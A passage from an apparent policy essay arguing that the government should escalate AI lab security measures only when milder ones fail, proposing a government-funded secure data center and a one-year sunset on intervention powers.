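Officials could use a more forceful measure only if they could show that milder ones would fail. The poor security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that voluntary effort has not been enough, which supports binding standards. The ratings don't yet support a takeover, because the federal government has never required state-grade security and can't show that such a requirement would fail.

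If officials try each measure in turn and state-grade security takes three years to build, they could discover that binding standards had failed when it was too late to do anything else. They can reduce this risk by preparing a stronger measure without using it. Harris and Harris thought the country might need to start building a secure, gigawatt-scale data center within months. The government could pay for one and rent it to companies, which would keep their models and staff. The data center would then be ready if Congress later decided on a national project.

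Under these limits, a current model that is merely useful in every office would justify binding standards at most. An automated AI researcher might justify stronger intervention, because the damage from its theft could be fast and lasting. The case for stronger intervention would depend on that damage and on the failure of milder measures, regardless of the model's value in other fields. Congress could also make any power to intervene this way expire after a year unless it votes to renew it, since an ordinary model now keeps its lead for less than a year.
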